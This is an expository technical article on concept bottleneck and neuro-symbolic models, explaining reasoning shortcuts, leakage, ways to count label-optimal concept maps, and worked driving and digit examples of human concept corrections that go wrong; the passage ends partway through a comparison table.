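# Misleading concept explanations and failed human corrections in models with wrongly grounded concepts

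## Models that predict through named concepts

A concept-based model is a classifier that first predicts a set of concepts and then derives its final answer, the label, from them. Concepts are named properties of the input that a person can understand, such as "pedestrian present" for a photograph of a street. An ordinary neural network goes directly from pixels to label, and its intermediate values have no names. With a concept-based model, people can read a short list of predicted concepts and change any that look wrong.

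Researchers built models of this kind for recognising faces and animals around 2009, but networks without a concept step soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the approach by showing that a modern network could predict through concepts with little loss of accuracy. The literature has grown quickly since then. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, reviewed more than 100 works, most of them from 2024 and 2025. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model of this kind with 8 billion parameters. According to its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), users can trace any generated token to human-readable concepts and strengthen or weaken particular concepts.

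### The two parts

Every concept-based model has a concept extractor and an inference layer. The extractor g is a neural network that turns the input x into one score per concept, usually a number between 0 and 1 that approximates the probability that the concept is present. The inference layer f turns these scores into a label, f(g(x)). In its pure form, the design is called a "bottleneck" because the inference layer receives only the scores, so the input can affect the label only through the concepts.

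Koh and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models (CBMs), in which training produces both parts and each training example has concept labels as well as a final label. Their knee x-rays came with ten clinical concepts recorded by radiologists, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and an overall grade for arthritis. Their 11,788 bird photographs came with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, and one of 200 species names. On the knees, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than a standard network (a root-mean-square error of 0.418 against 0.441, on grades from 0 to 3). On the birds, the best bottleneck model did somewhat worse, misidentifying 19.9% of the photographs compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

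A neuro-symbolic predictor has the same two parts, but people write the inference layer as logical rules linking concepts to the label, such as a fragment of traffic law, and only the extractor learns. The training examples usually carry only final labels because labelling every concept in every image is expensive, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out. When the predicted label is wrong, the learning algorithm works backwards through the rules and adjusts the extractor so that its scores come closer to producing the right label. The people who wrote a rule about pedestrians expect the "pedestrian" score to show whether one is in the image, but training examples with only final labels don't record that.

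Designs differ in how they apply the rules. DeepProbLog, probably the best known, computes the probability of each label from the concept probabilities and gives zero probability to any label that would break the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. In abductive learning, the algorithm searches for concept values that are close to the extractor's prediction and yield the correct label, then trains the extractor on those values. The Semantic Loss uses the rules only during training, as a penalty; afterwards the network outputs its label directly, without them.

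The border between the two families is not sharp. Some CBMs get their concept labels from another AI model instead of from people, some get none, and some neuro-symbolic models learn their rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats both families as the same pair of functions, where supplying rules means fixing the second function in advance. When assessing a particular system, knowing whether people or training produced the inference layer and where any concept labels came from is more informative than knowing which family the system belongs to.

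### One image, from scores to correction

A driving task makes all this concrete. Researchers often use BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images in which a model must work out which of four actions are safe (forward, stop, left, right) from 21 concepts describing the road. A cut-down version needs only two concepts, "pedestrian" and "red light", and one rule: the car must stop if either is present, and may go otherwise. In logical notation,

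stop ⇔ (pedestrian ∨ red light).

Suppose the camera faces a clear road with a green signal, and a red shop sign hangs beside it. The extractor mistakes the sign for a traffic light and scores "red light" at 0.9 and "pedestrian" at 0.2. (The scores come from an example by Marconato and colleagues; the shop sign is added here.) A predictor like DeepProbLog treats the scores as independent probabilities, lists every combination of concepts, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations for which the rule gives "stop".

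| Red light | Pedestrian | Label under the rule | Probability as predicted | Probability after setting "red light" to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | stop | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 |
| yes | no | stop | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 |
| no | yes | stop | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |
| no | no | go | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.80 |

The first three rows sum to 0.92, so the label is "stop". The concept explanation, the predicted concepts that a user sees as the reason for the label, is "red light". A passenger reading it can tell that it is wrong because the signal is green. She sets "red light" to 0 and the model recomputes. The probability of stopping drops to 0.20, and the label correctly changes to "go".

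The explanation in this case described the model correctly, since the "red light" score did make the car stop, even though there was no red light on the road. Setting the score to 0 worked as a correction because the score generally tracks red lights and the shop sign had caused a single error.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same sequence for a CBM with a learned inference layer. In its example, the extractor misses a bird's striped chest and the model predicts the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" on, the model predicts the right one. The paper attributes the appeal of CBMs to two promises: a person can read why the model reached its decision, and a person who spots a mistake among the concepts can correct it and get a better answer. Neuro-symbolic predictors come with much the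 same promises.

### What an intervention changes

In an intervention, a person replaces a concept's predicted value with one they choose, and the model recomputes the label. When the new value is the true one, the intervention is also a correction. The passenger's intervention was partial because she changed "red light" but left "pedestrian" at its predicted 0.2. If she had set both to 0, the probability of stopping would have fallen to 0.

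Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing in the world. In their example, swelling in a knee may not cause arthritis, but giving the model the correct value for swelling can still improve the predicted arthritis grade if the two are correlated.

For an edit to correct the label, the model must also compute the label from the edited concept. Some networks instead predict concepts and labels side by side from the same image, so editing the concepts doesn't change the label. By the same reasoning, if a model used its rules only as a Semantic Loss during training, people can read its concepts but can't correct the label by editing them, unless its developers add an inference layer that takes the concepts as input.

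How a person enters the new value depends on whether the score is soft or hard. A soft score reaches the inference layer unchanged from the extractor, so the layer receives 0.9 for "red light". A hard score is either yes or no, and the simplest way to get one is to apply a threshold. The models in *CB-SLICE* (2026) count a concept as present if its probability is at least 0.5, which would turn 0.9 into 1 and 0.2 into 0. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) also use an inference layer that accepts only yes-or-no values, but their model keeps the uncertainty by averaging its answers over the possible combinations of values, weighted by their probability. The table above shows the same calculation with a fixed rule instead of a learned layer.

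When a model passes on hard scores or soft probabilities, a person corrects a concept by setting it to 0 or 1. Many CBMs instead pass on logits, which are raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no number obviously means "definitely present". Koh and colleagues set a present concept to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training and an absent one to the 5th. They admit that this choice is ad hoc and suspect it made corrections less effective in their bird model.

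### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck model

A CBM learns both parts, so its developers must decide what to train each part on. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures, which are still the standard ones.

In independent training, the extractor learns to predict the human concept labels, and the inference layer separately learns to predict the final label from those same human labels. A CBM for the driving task would learn when to stop from people's notes on who and what was in the road, never from the extractor's guesses. Sequential training starts with the extractor, then trains the layer on the scores the finished extractor produces, errors included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

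label loss + λ × concept loss,

where a loss measures how far predictions fall from the truth and λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ close to 0 the model turns into an ordinary network that happens to have a narrow layer in the middle. With a very large λ it behaves like the sequential version.

Each choice has a drawback. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), but the layer learns from true concept values and then has to use predicted ones, which can be wrong. On the knee x-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the other two without corrections (an error of 0.435 against 0.418). Once the experimenters replaced all ten concepts with their true values, it was the best of the three, because it then received the kind of input it had learned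 from.

Corrections helped a good deal in those experiments. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset's own records, so they were free of the mistakes that real users will sometimes make. One joint model, however, got slightly worse when it received the true values. It had been trained with λ set to 0.01, which gave the label far more weight than the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that most models on a synthetic benchmark also gained from corrections, but some lost accuracy when an automated procedure had supplied the list of concepts.

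### Right labels, wrong concepts

Label accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model gives the right final answer. Concept accuracy is the share for which it predicts a concept correctly, usually averaged over all concepts. When the rules are correct, a model that gets every concept right also gets every label right. But a model can also get every label right while getting concepts wrong, which causes much of the trouble with these models.

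Suppose that, of 100 street images, 40 show a red light and no pedestrian, 20 show a pedestrian and no red light, and 40 show neither. Suppose also that an extractor switches on "red light" whenever it detects either one, and never switches on "pedestrian". The rule then gives the right label on all 100 images. Each concept is wrong on the same 20 images, so concept accuracy is 80%, but the model never reports a pedestrian and gives a false explanation for one in three of its stops (20 of 60).

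Real models show larger gaps between label and concept scores. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained several models on a computer-generated version of the driving task and graded them by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. DeepProbLog, trained on final labels only, scored 0.80 on labels and 0.49 on concepts. When trained to add two handwritten digits using only some digit combinations, it scored 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits. A CBM trained with some concept labels for about 700 driving examples scored 0.60 on labels and 0.61 on concepts. The researchers attributed its low label score to a linear inference layer too simple for the traffic rules. Someone choosing between the two driving models by label score alone would have picked DeepProbLog,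 even though its concepts were worse.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists a third property beside these two, intervenability, which is whether the labels improve as a person supplies more true concepts. It needs its own test because, as Koh and colleagues found earlier, two models with similar label and concept accuracy could respond quite differently to the same corrections.

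Two faults can make a model's concept explanations misleading and human corrections ineffective, even when its labels are correct. First, a concept can have the wrong meaning, as when "red light" also stands for pedestrians. Researchers call a set of such concepts a reasoning shortcut if it still yields correct labels under the given rules. Second, the exact value of a soft concept score may encode information about the label that the true concept does not contain, which researchers call leakage.

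Someone who has to approve such a model for use can check for both faults. Before training, the rules and the training data are often enough to determine whether a model could predict the right labels from the wrong concepts. After training, the reviewer can test more closely whether each concept's score tracks the concept it is named for, and what happens to the label when a person corrects one concept and leaves the others alone. The reviewer can then use the results to judge how far a user should believe an explanation, whether a repair is worth the concept labels it would require, and how much an overseer can learn about a system by reading its concepts.

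## Finding out whether a task allows wrong concepts

When a neuro-symbolic predictor is trained on final labels alone, two sets of concept values that lead to the same label under the rules also have the same training loss, so training does not favour the true set. Marconato and colleagues prove this by construction in their 2026 overview. They take an extractor that gets every concept right, pick two sets of concept values that share a label, and build a second extractor that outputs one set where it should output the other. The second extractor fits the labels exactly as well as the first, even with unlimited data.

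Anyone who has the rules, and knows which combinations of concepts occur in the data, can look for such swaps before training a model.

### The definition and the count

An image has true concept values g, and the extractor predicts values c. In the driving task both are pairs (red light, pedestrian), so g = (0, 1) means a pedestrian and no red light. If the extractor predicts the same values for all images with the same true concepts, a map α from true values to predicted ones, c = α(g), fully describes it. The rules β turn a pair of concept values into a label. For a perfect extractor, α is the identity map, so α(g) = g for every g.

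A map α is label-optimal if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, meaning the predicted concepts lead to the correct label. A reasoning shortcut is a label-optimal map that is not the identity.

This definition simplifies the one in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023), which also covers extractors that output probabilities. There, a shortcut is any extractor that reaches the highest possible likelihood on the training labels without matching the true concepts. The likelihood condition separates shortcuts from ordinary mistakes. Concept errors that lower label accuracy tend to shrink with better training or more examples, but a shortcut doesn't lower label accuracy. Shortcuts matter to people who read the concepts, edit them or reuse them under other rules. Someone who only needs correct labels on familiar data can ignore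 them, as the 2026 overview points out.

The 2023 paper also gives a formula for the number of label-optimal maps:

Σ over α in A of 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in supp(G) }.

A is the set of all maps the extractor can implement. The support, supp(G), is the set of true concept combinations that occur in the data. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if a map gives the correct label on all of those combinations and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the maps that pass. The identity always passes, so the number of shortcuts is the sum minus 1.

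The count is easy to calculate when the extractor can implement any map and every combination occurs in the data. If n combinations share a label, the extractor can map each of them to any of the n without changing the label, which allows nⁿ arrangements. Multiplying these numbers over all labels gives the total.

### Twenty-six shortcuts in the driving rule

Under the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", there are four possible scenes.

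| True scene | Correct label | Predicted concepts that give this label | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | 1 |
| Red light only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Pedestrian only | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |
| Both | stop | red light, pedestrian, or both | 3 |

The scene with neither concept must map to itself because no other pair gives "go". Each of the three "stop" scenes can map to any of the three "stop" pairs, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the 256 possible maps label every scene correctly. One is the identity and the other 26 are shortcuts.

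Some of the 26 wrong maps have mild errors. One errs only by leaving out the pedestrian when there is also a red light. Another swaps the two concepts whenever only one is present. A third reports only a red light in all three "stop" scenes, like the extractor in the earlier example with 100 street images. For a scene with only a pedestrian, nine of the 27 maps are correct, nine predict both concepts, and nine predict only a red light.

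More footage of the same kind doesn't change these numbers. Another million images would show new pedestrians in new weather, but every image would still belong to one of the four rows already in the table.

Marconato and colleagues tested this with exhaustive data. In one task, the label was the parity of three yes-or-no concepts (whether an odd number of them were true), and the training set contained all eight combinations. Four combinations give each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps are label-optimal. The researchers trained DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they had 30 nearly optimal models of each, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. In another task, the models added two handwritten digits, with all 100 pairs in the data and one network reading both digits together. There, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and 100% of the Logic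 Tensor Networks learned a shortcut.

The rule Y = 2A + B, where A and B are yes-or-no concepts, allows no shortcuts. The four combinations of A and B give the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. No two share a label, so the number of label-optimal maps is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. With Y = A + B, two combinations give the label 1, so four maps are label-optimal and three of them are shortcuts.

However, 2A + B is just the two concept values written as one number, so anyone who can supply that label for every image has in effect labelled the concepts. Real labels are usually much coarser. The 21 concepts of the full BDD-OIA task allow about two million combinations before the rules exclude any, while its four actions allow at most 16 different labels.

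### What sets the count

Marconato and colleagues trace the number of shortcuts to the rules, the coverage of the data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor. Applying their formulas to the two-concept driving rule shows how much each factor can matter.

| Change to the driving task | Label-optimal maps | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27 | 26 |
| The model must also learn an ambulance's rule | 4 | 3 |
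| No training image shows both a red light and a pedestrian | 36 | 35 |
| The concepts must suffice to tell all four scenes apart | 6 | 5 |
| People label the concepts in the pedestrian-only scenes | 9 | 8 |
| Each score depends only on its own true concept | 1 | 0 |

In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. If every training scene is labeled with the correct action for both the car and the ambulance, a lone red light no longer has the same labels as a lone pedestrian, and the extractor can't confuse them. The remaining shortcuts misreport the red light only when a pedestrian is also present. An extractor that learned from the car's rule alone would be dangerous in the ambulance, because if it reported pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance wouldn't stop for them in an emergency.

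Gaps in the data allow more wrong concepts. If no images show both concepts, the data doesn't restrict the extractor's output for such a scene, so there are four possible outputs instead of three. In nine of the 36 maps, the extractor reports neither concept for that scene, and the car would go.

The fourth and fifth rows describe changes to the training objective. Developers can add a term that rewards the model for reconstructing the input from its concepts, which in the ideal case forces different scenes to have different concept values. That rules out reporting "red light" for everything but still allows a swap. Labelling the concepts in one type of "stop" scene fixes the concepts for that scene but leaves three choices for each of the other two.

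Disentanglement, in the last row, has the largest effect. An extractor is disentangled if each predicted concept depends only on the corresponding true concept. "Red light" then cannot respond to pedestrians, and the rule eliminates every other mistake. Developers disentangle extractors for handwritten digits by running the same network on each digit separately. When Marconato and colleagues did this for the parity and addition tasks with complete data, no model learned a shortcut. The 100 pairs of digits have only 19 possible sums, but pairs of equal digits determine how the model must read each digit. If it must output 8 for two 4s and reads both the same way, it has to read each as 4. A street photograph is harder to divide because the pedestrian and the traffic light share one image.

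Disentanglement also fails to prevent wrong concepts when the data has gaps. In a version of the addition task with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones, a model can read 4 as 9 and 8 as 3 and still get 12 for 4 + 8. Over ten runs with disentangled extractors, models trained with the Semantic Loss had an average F1 score of 0.99 on the sums and 0.002 on the digits.

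### Software for larger tasks

Multiplying choices by hand works for a handful of concepts. For larger tasks, one can use countrss, a program in the rsbench benchmark suite (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024). *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes how the program generates every possible combination of true concept values and encodes the problem as one large logical formula with yes-or-no variables.

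For the driving rule, such a formula could use 16 variables, one for each way of pairing a true scene with a predicted one. It would require that each true scene is paired with exactly one predicted scene, and that the predicted scene gives the correct label. Each solution to the formula is then one label-optimal map, and there are 27. When there are too many solutions to count exactly, an approximate counter can estimate the number. Bortolotti and colleagues used one called approxMC for their hardest cases. It splits the solutions at random into groups of similar size, counts one small group and scales up.

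The approach becomes impractical when there are too many combinations to generate. One benchmark task has 18 concepts with three values each, or about 387 million combinations.

Takemura and colleagues address the narrower question of whether any shortcut exists. Their procedure takes as input the things the network must recognise, the names it can give them, the constraints that follow from the training examples, and the intended assignment of names. It first checks that the intended assignment satisfies the constraints. If it doesn't, the rules or the examples contain a mistake. The procedure then excludes that assignment and uses a logic solver to search for another that satisfies the constraints. If the solver finds none, the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise, a reviewer can read the assignments it finds to see which concepts the model might confuse.

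One of their examples has the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the digits 0 and 1. For 2, 3 and 4, the solver finds two wrong readings that still satisfy the other sums. A model could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Or it could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2.

Both alternatives use one name for two different digits. The paper's theory assumes that assignments are one-to-one, which rules out both alternatives, so the task counts as free of shortcuts. The paper defends this assumption as natural for classification, but it is risky for a reviewer because ordinary training doesn't stop a network from giving two things the same name. In two of the paper's eight benchmark tasks, the one-to-one search found no shortcuts, while the unrestricted search found two in one task and four in the other. The driving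 shortcut that reports every reason to stop as a red light isn't one-to-one either. The software supports both searches, and the unrestricted one is the safer default unless something in the system forces different inputs to have different concept values.

Trying only swaps of two concepts is quicker but can miss shortcuts. Suppose the only constraints are that a second symbol is one more than the first and a third is one more than the second, counting 0, 1, 2 and then 0 again. No swap of two values satisfies both constraints, but shifting all three by one does. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut is therefore quick to verify, but ruling out every shortcut may take an exhaustive search in the worst case. On the eight benchmark tasks, the searches took about half a second or less, though they stopped after finding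 10,000 shortcuts.

Software also helps prevent counting errors. For the addition task with 16 pairs, Marconato and colleagues count 7 × 7 = 49 label-optimal maps. But solving their equations gives six solutions for the even digits and six for the odd ones, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 maps. Takemura and colleagues' solver found 35 shortcuts, which matches 36 once the correct map is excluded. Only one of the 35 is one-to-one, and it swaps every even digit with an odd one.

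For BDD-OIA, the search hit its limit of 10,000. It used between two and eight artificial examples for each task of this kind, and more examples could only remove shortcuts, so 10,000 isn't a count for the real dataset. Marconato and colleagues had instead calculated a total from the rules, splitting the concepts into one group for driving on and stopping, one for turning left and one for turning right. Their formula gives roughly 10⁹⁰³ label-optimal maps if every combination occurs in the data and the extractor can implement any map within a group.

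### What the counts assume

The counting formula is exact only under four conditions. Each image must determine its concepts. If a lorry hides the pedestrian, no extractor can recover the true values from the image. The concepts must determine a single correct label, so the rules must be right and the list of concepts must include everything that affects the label. The extractor must be flexible enough to implement every map in A, and training must reach the best possible fit to the labels.

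The formula counts only deterministic maps, which always turn the same true concepts into the same predicted ones. Real extractors output probabilities, so more maps are possible. If "red light" has a score of 1, the driving rule gives "stop" whether "pedestrian" is at 0, 0.3 or 1, so training on the label does not correct the pedestrian score. Marconato and colleagues show that blends of label-optimal maps are also label-optimal in probabilistic logic, although DeepProbLog cannot express all of them. For example, a half-and-half blend of "red light only" and "pedestrian only" would need a score of 0.5 for each concept. DeepProbLog treats the two concepts as independent, so it would give a probability of 0.25 to neither being present.

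The paper also proves that, under the first two conditions, every optimal solution in probabilistic logic is a blend of deterministic ones. So if the identity is the only deterministic solution, any model that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts.

A total above 1 means a model could learn the wrong concepts, but it isn't a measure of how likely that is. A model can still learn the intended concepts when shortcuts exist, and it can go wrong when there is only one shortcut. Marconato and colleagues trained models on just three sums, 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3. The only shortcut reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks each averaged a score of about zero on the digits over ten runs. A small number of shortcuts is therefore little reassurance unless it is zero.

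### When the model also learns the rule

A CBM learns both its concepts and its inference layer, so a wrong layer can compensate for wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues extend the definition to this case by considering pairs of a map α and a learned layer β. Without concept labels, the learned concepts have no names, so it does no harm if the model stores "pedestrian" in the first position instead of the second, or uses 0 for present and 1 for absent. A pair has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to such reordering and renaming, and its layer undoes these changes before applying the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair that fits the labels perfectly but doesn't have the intended semantics.

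The failure can lie in the concepts, the layer or both. The number of joint shortcuts is the number of label-optimal pairs minus the number of acceptable pairs.

This count can also be done by hand for the driving rule. A layer assigns "go" or "stop" to each of the four concept pairs, so there are 16 possible layers. If a layer assigns "go" to k of the pairs, the empty road can map to any of those k, and each of the three "stop" scenes can map to any of the other 4 − k. The layer therefore has k × (4 − k)³ label-optimal maps. There are four layers with k = 1, six with k = 2 and four with k = 3, which gives 108 + 96 + 12 = 216 label-optimal pairs. Eight of these are acceptable, because the two concepts can be in either order and each can be coded in two ways. The other 208 are joint shortcuts, compared with 26 shortcuts when people supply the rule.

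There are more shortcuts when the rule isn't supplied because it no longer fixes which concept values mean "go". Any of the four pairs can mean "go", as long as the layer and the extractor agree. The gap grows quickly with the size of the task. Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts for a task in which the model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. In one small version, they found 63 shortcuts with the rule supplied and about 111,000 joint shortcuts without it. In the largest version they counted, they found about 262,000 with the rule and 5 × 10²⁰ without it.

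Most of that excess comes from layers that differ only on concept values that the extractor never outputs. If these count as the same layer, the 111,000 joint shortcuts fall to 127, the 5 × 10²⁰ to about 4 million, and the 208 in the driving example to 100. The unused parts of a layer do not affect the model's own predictions. However, a person who edits a concept can create a combination that the extractor never produced, and the label then depends on those unused parts.

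Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics. Besides conditions like those above, this requires that spreading probability over several sets of concept values can never increase the layer's confidence in a label. They show that this last condition holds for most of the designs they tested, but not for CBMs in general.

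### What trained models learn

The best evidence that these counts matter in practice comes from two tasks that use the same images. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models to predict either the sum of two handwritten digits or only whether the sum was odd. When the digits are processed separately and the data include all 100 pairs, the sum task has no shortcuts of either type, while the odd-or-even task has many. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs. DeepProbLog received the correct rule, while the CBM and Deep Symbolic Learning, a neuro-symbolic method, had to learn one. None of the models had concept labels.

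| Model | Sum: labels | Sum: concepts | Odd or even: labels | Odd or even: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |

The researchers matched learned concept values to true ones as well as they could before scoring, so harmless renaming doesn't explain the low scores. Many models had merged several digits into one concept value. The researchers attributed this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest solution that works. A model needs only two concept values, not ten, to tell odd sums from even ones.

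In a further experiment, the training data had no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A CBM without concept labels scored 0.99 on new images of the kinds of pair in its training data and 0.01 on the missing kind. According to the researchers, such models learn to record whether each digit is odd and then subtract one value from the other, which works for every pair in the training data but fails on the missing kind.

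Digit tasks are artificial, so the driving experiment by Marconato and colleagues is better evidence about real use. It used the full BDD-OIA task, with about 16,000 dashcam frames for training and 4,500 for testing. An existing object-detection network turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network predicted the 21 concepts from these. DeepProbLog then applied rules such as "stop and move forward exclude each other" and "the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle". The researchers trained this system both with final labels only and with concept labels added. They also trained an extractor on the concept labels alone, froze it, and applied the rules to its output. They compared these with an earlier CBM that had concept labels and could learn additional, unnamed concepts.

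| Model | F1 on actions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, final labels only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| DeepProbLog, final and concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| Extractor trained on concept labels only, then rules | 0.648 | 0.603 |
| Earlier CBM with concept labels | 0.708 | 0.621 |

Concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score by 0.21 and lowered its action score by 0.03.

The formal definition of a shortcut doesn't strictly apply to this experiment, because it requires a perfect fit and the action score was only 0.71. Some of the concept errors must also be ordinary ones, since even the models with full concept labels only reached about 0.6. But ordinary difficulty can't account for the whole gap between 0.39 and 0.60, because DeepProbLog closed it once it had concept labels. Without those labels, its concept score also varied much more between its ten runs (a standard deviation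 of 0.062, against 0.001 with labels), which would make sense if different runs had learned different shortcuts.

In each confusion matrix, a row stands for a true combination of concepts and a column for a predicted one, so an accurate extractor fills the diagonal. For some actions, DeepProbLog without concept labels put every row in the same column, which means it predicted the same concepts whatever the true reasons for the action were. A user would have read the same explanation each time. With concept labels, the entries moved much closer to the diagonal for every action except turning left, where the annotations were poor. In many frames where a left turn was possible, annotators had marked as absent the concepts that would justify it, and the model learned to predict them as absent too.

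## Tracing what a human correction does to a misgrounded model

A concept is misgrounded when its score does not track the property in its name. In a car that uses the extractor from the earlier example of 100 street images, the "red light" output switches on for a red light or a pedestrian, and the "pedestrian" output never switches on. Both concepts are therefore misgrounded, even though every label is right.

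Now a pedestrian crosses in front of the car while the signal is green. The extractor outputs 1 for "red light" and 0 for "pedestrian", the rule gives "stop", and the passenger reads that the car has stopped for a red light. Marconato and colleagues use a scene like this to show that a correct decision can come with a false explanation. The passenger can see that both values are wrong, and she can set "red light" to 0, "pedestrian" to 1, or both.

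### Edits under the fixed rule

The last column of the table shows the same edits in a predictor like DeepProbLog, with starting scores of 0.95 for "red light" and 0.02 for "pedestrian".

| Edit | Red light | Pedestrian | Label | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | stop | 0.95 |
| Set "pedestrian" to 1 | 1 | 1 | stop | 1.00 |
| Set "red light" to 0 | 0 | 0 | go | 0.02 |
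| Both | 0 | 1 | stop | 1.00 |

The car stays stopped throughout if she corrects "pedestrian" first, but if she starts with "red light", it can drive at the pedestrian until she makes the second correction. She will probably start with "red light", because the screen shows it as the reason and anyone can see that it is wrong.

In the earlier example with the red shop sign, a passenger made the same edit for the same reason, and the car correctly drove on because the edit only removed a mistake. In this case, the "red light" score also holds the model's only information about the pedestrian, so setting it to its true value erases that information.

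The damage is easy to miss if one looks only at concept accuracy. In the 100 street images (40 with only a red light, 20 with only a pedestrian, 40 with neither), correcting "red light" throughout raises concept accuracy from 80% to 90% but lowers label accuracy from 100% to 80%. Correcting "pedestrian" instead also raises concept accuracy to 90%, but label accuracy stays at 100%.

Once "red light" is 0, the probability of stopping equals the "pedestrian" score. Training on labels did not correct that score while "red light" was at 1, so two cars with identical labels could have "pedestrian" at 0.02 and 0.6 in this scene. The same edit would then make the first car go and keep the second stopped.

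Not every shortcut is dangerous in this way. An extractor that outputs both "red light" and "pedestrian" whenever it detects a pedestrian gives an equally false explanation, but if a human sets "red light" to 0, "pedestrian" stays at 1 and the car still stops.

Under an "or" rule, adding a reason to stop can never make the car go, so a careful passenger could add missing reasons before deleting false ones. Other rules have no safe order. For example, the earlier shortcut reads 4 as 9 and 8 as 3 and still gets 12 for 4 + 8. Correcting only the first digit gives 4 + 3 = 7, correcting only the second gives 9 + 8 = 17, and correcting both gives 12 again. Whenever the sum is right but one digit is wrong, the other must be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, so correcting only one always makes the sum wrong.

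No published experiment appears to edit concepts one at a time in a model known to have learned a reasoning shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues say that shortcuts damage intervenability, but they do not test single edits. This gap matters less when the rule that maps concepts to labels is fixed, because anyone can then work out the label from the edited values. The open empirical questions are how often trained extractors fail in this way and which concept people correct first.

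The closest measured pattern comes from concept bottleneck models (CBMs). *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced randomly chosen groups of predicted concepts with their true values, one group after another. In jointly trained models with soft scores, accuracy dipped markedly partway through. The paper attributes the dips to leakage. Errors that cancel each other out could produce a similar curve, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

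Some newer models, such as the one in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), adjust the remaining concepts after each correction, so the table would not describe them. On bird photographs, these adjustments improved the concept scores beyond those of a competing model. On a set of animal photographs, the scores got slightly worse at first, then recovered as people made more corrections. Such a model would correct the faulty car only if it had learned to raise "pedestrian" when someone lowers "red light", and it would have little to learn that from because the "pedestrian" output never switches on.

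### The same edits with a learned layer

Suppose training also produced the inference layer. The extractor outputs only two of the four concept pairs, "neither" and "red light only", so the training data determine the layer's response to those two but not to the other two. Four layers therefore fit the data perfectly. One applies the correct rule, and another ignores "pedestrian" and stops only for "red light".

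It is easy to see how training could arrive at the layer that ignores pedestrians. Let the layer compute

6 × red light + w × pedestrian − 3

and turn the result into a probability of stopping with the logistic function, which maps 3 to about 0.95 and −3 to about 0.05. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the value that the weight multiplies. "Pedestrian" was 0 in every training image, so label errors never change w, and it stays near its small starting value, say 0.1. Setting "pedestrian" to 1 on an otherwise empty road then raises the probability of stopping from 4.7% to 5.2%.

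The next table compares this layer with the fixed rule. Any probability above one half counts as "stop". The table also adds a second scene, in which the extractor misses the pedestrian, perhaps because it is dark.

| Scene and edit | Red light, pedestrian | Fixed rule | Learned layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as a red light, no edit | 1, 0 | stop | stop |
| Set "pedestrian" to 1 | 1, 1 | stop | stop |
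| Set "red light" to 0 | 0, 0 | go | go |
| Both | 0, 1 | stop | **go** |
| Pedestrian missed, no edit | 0, 0 | go | go |
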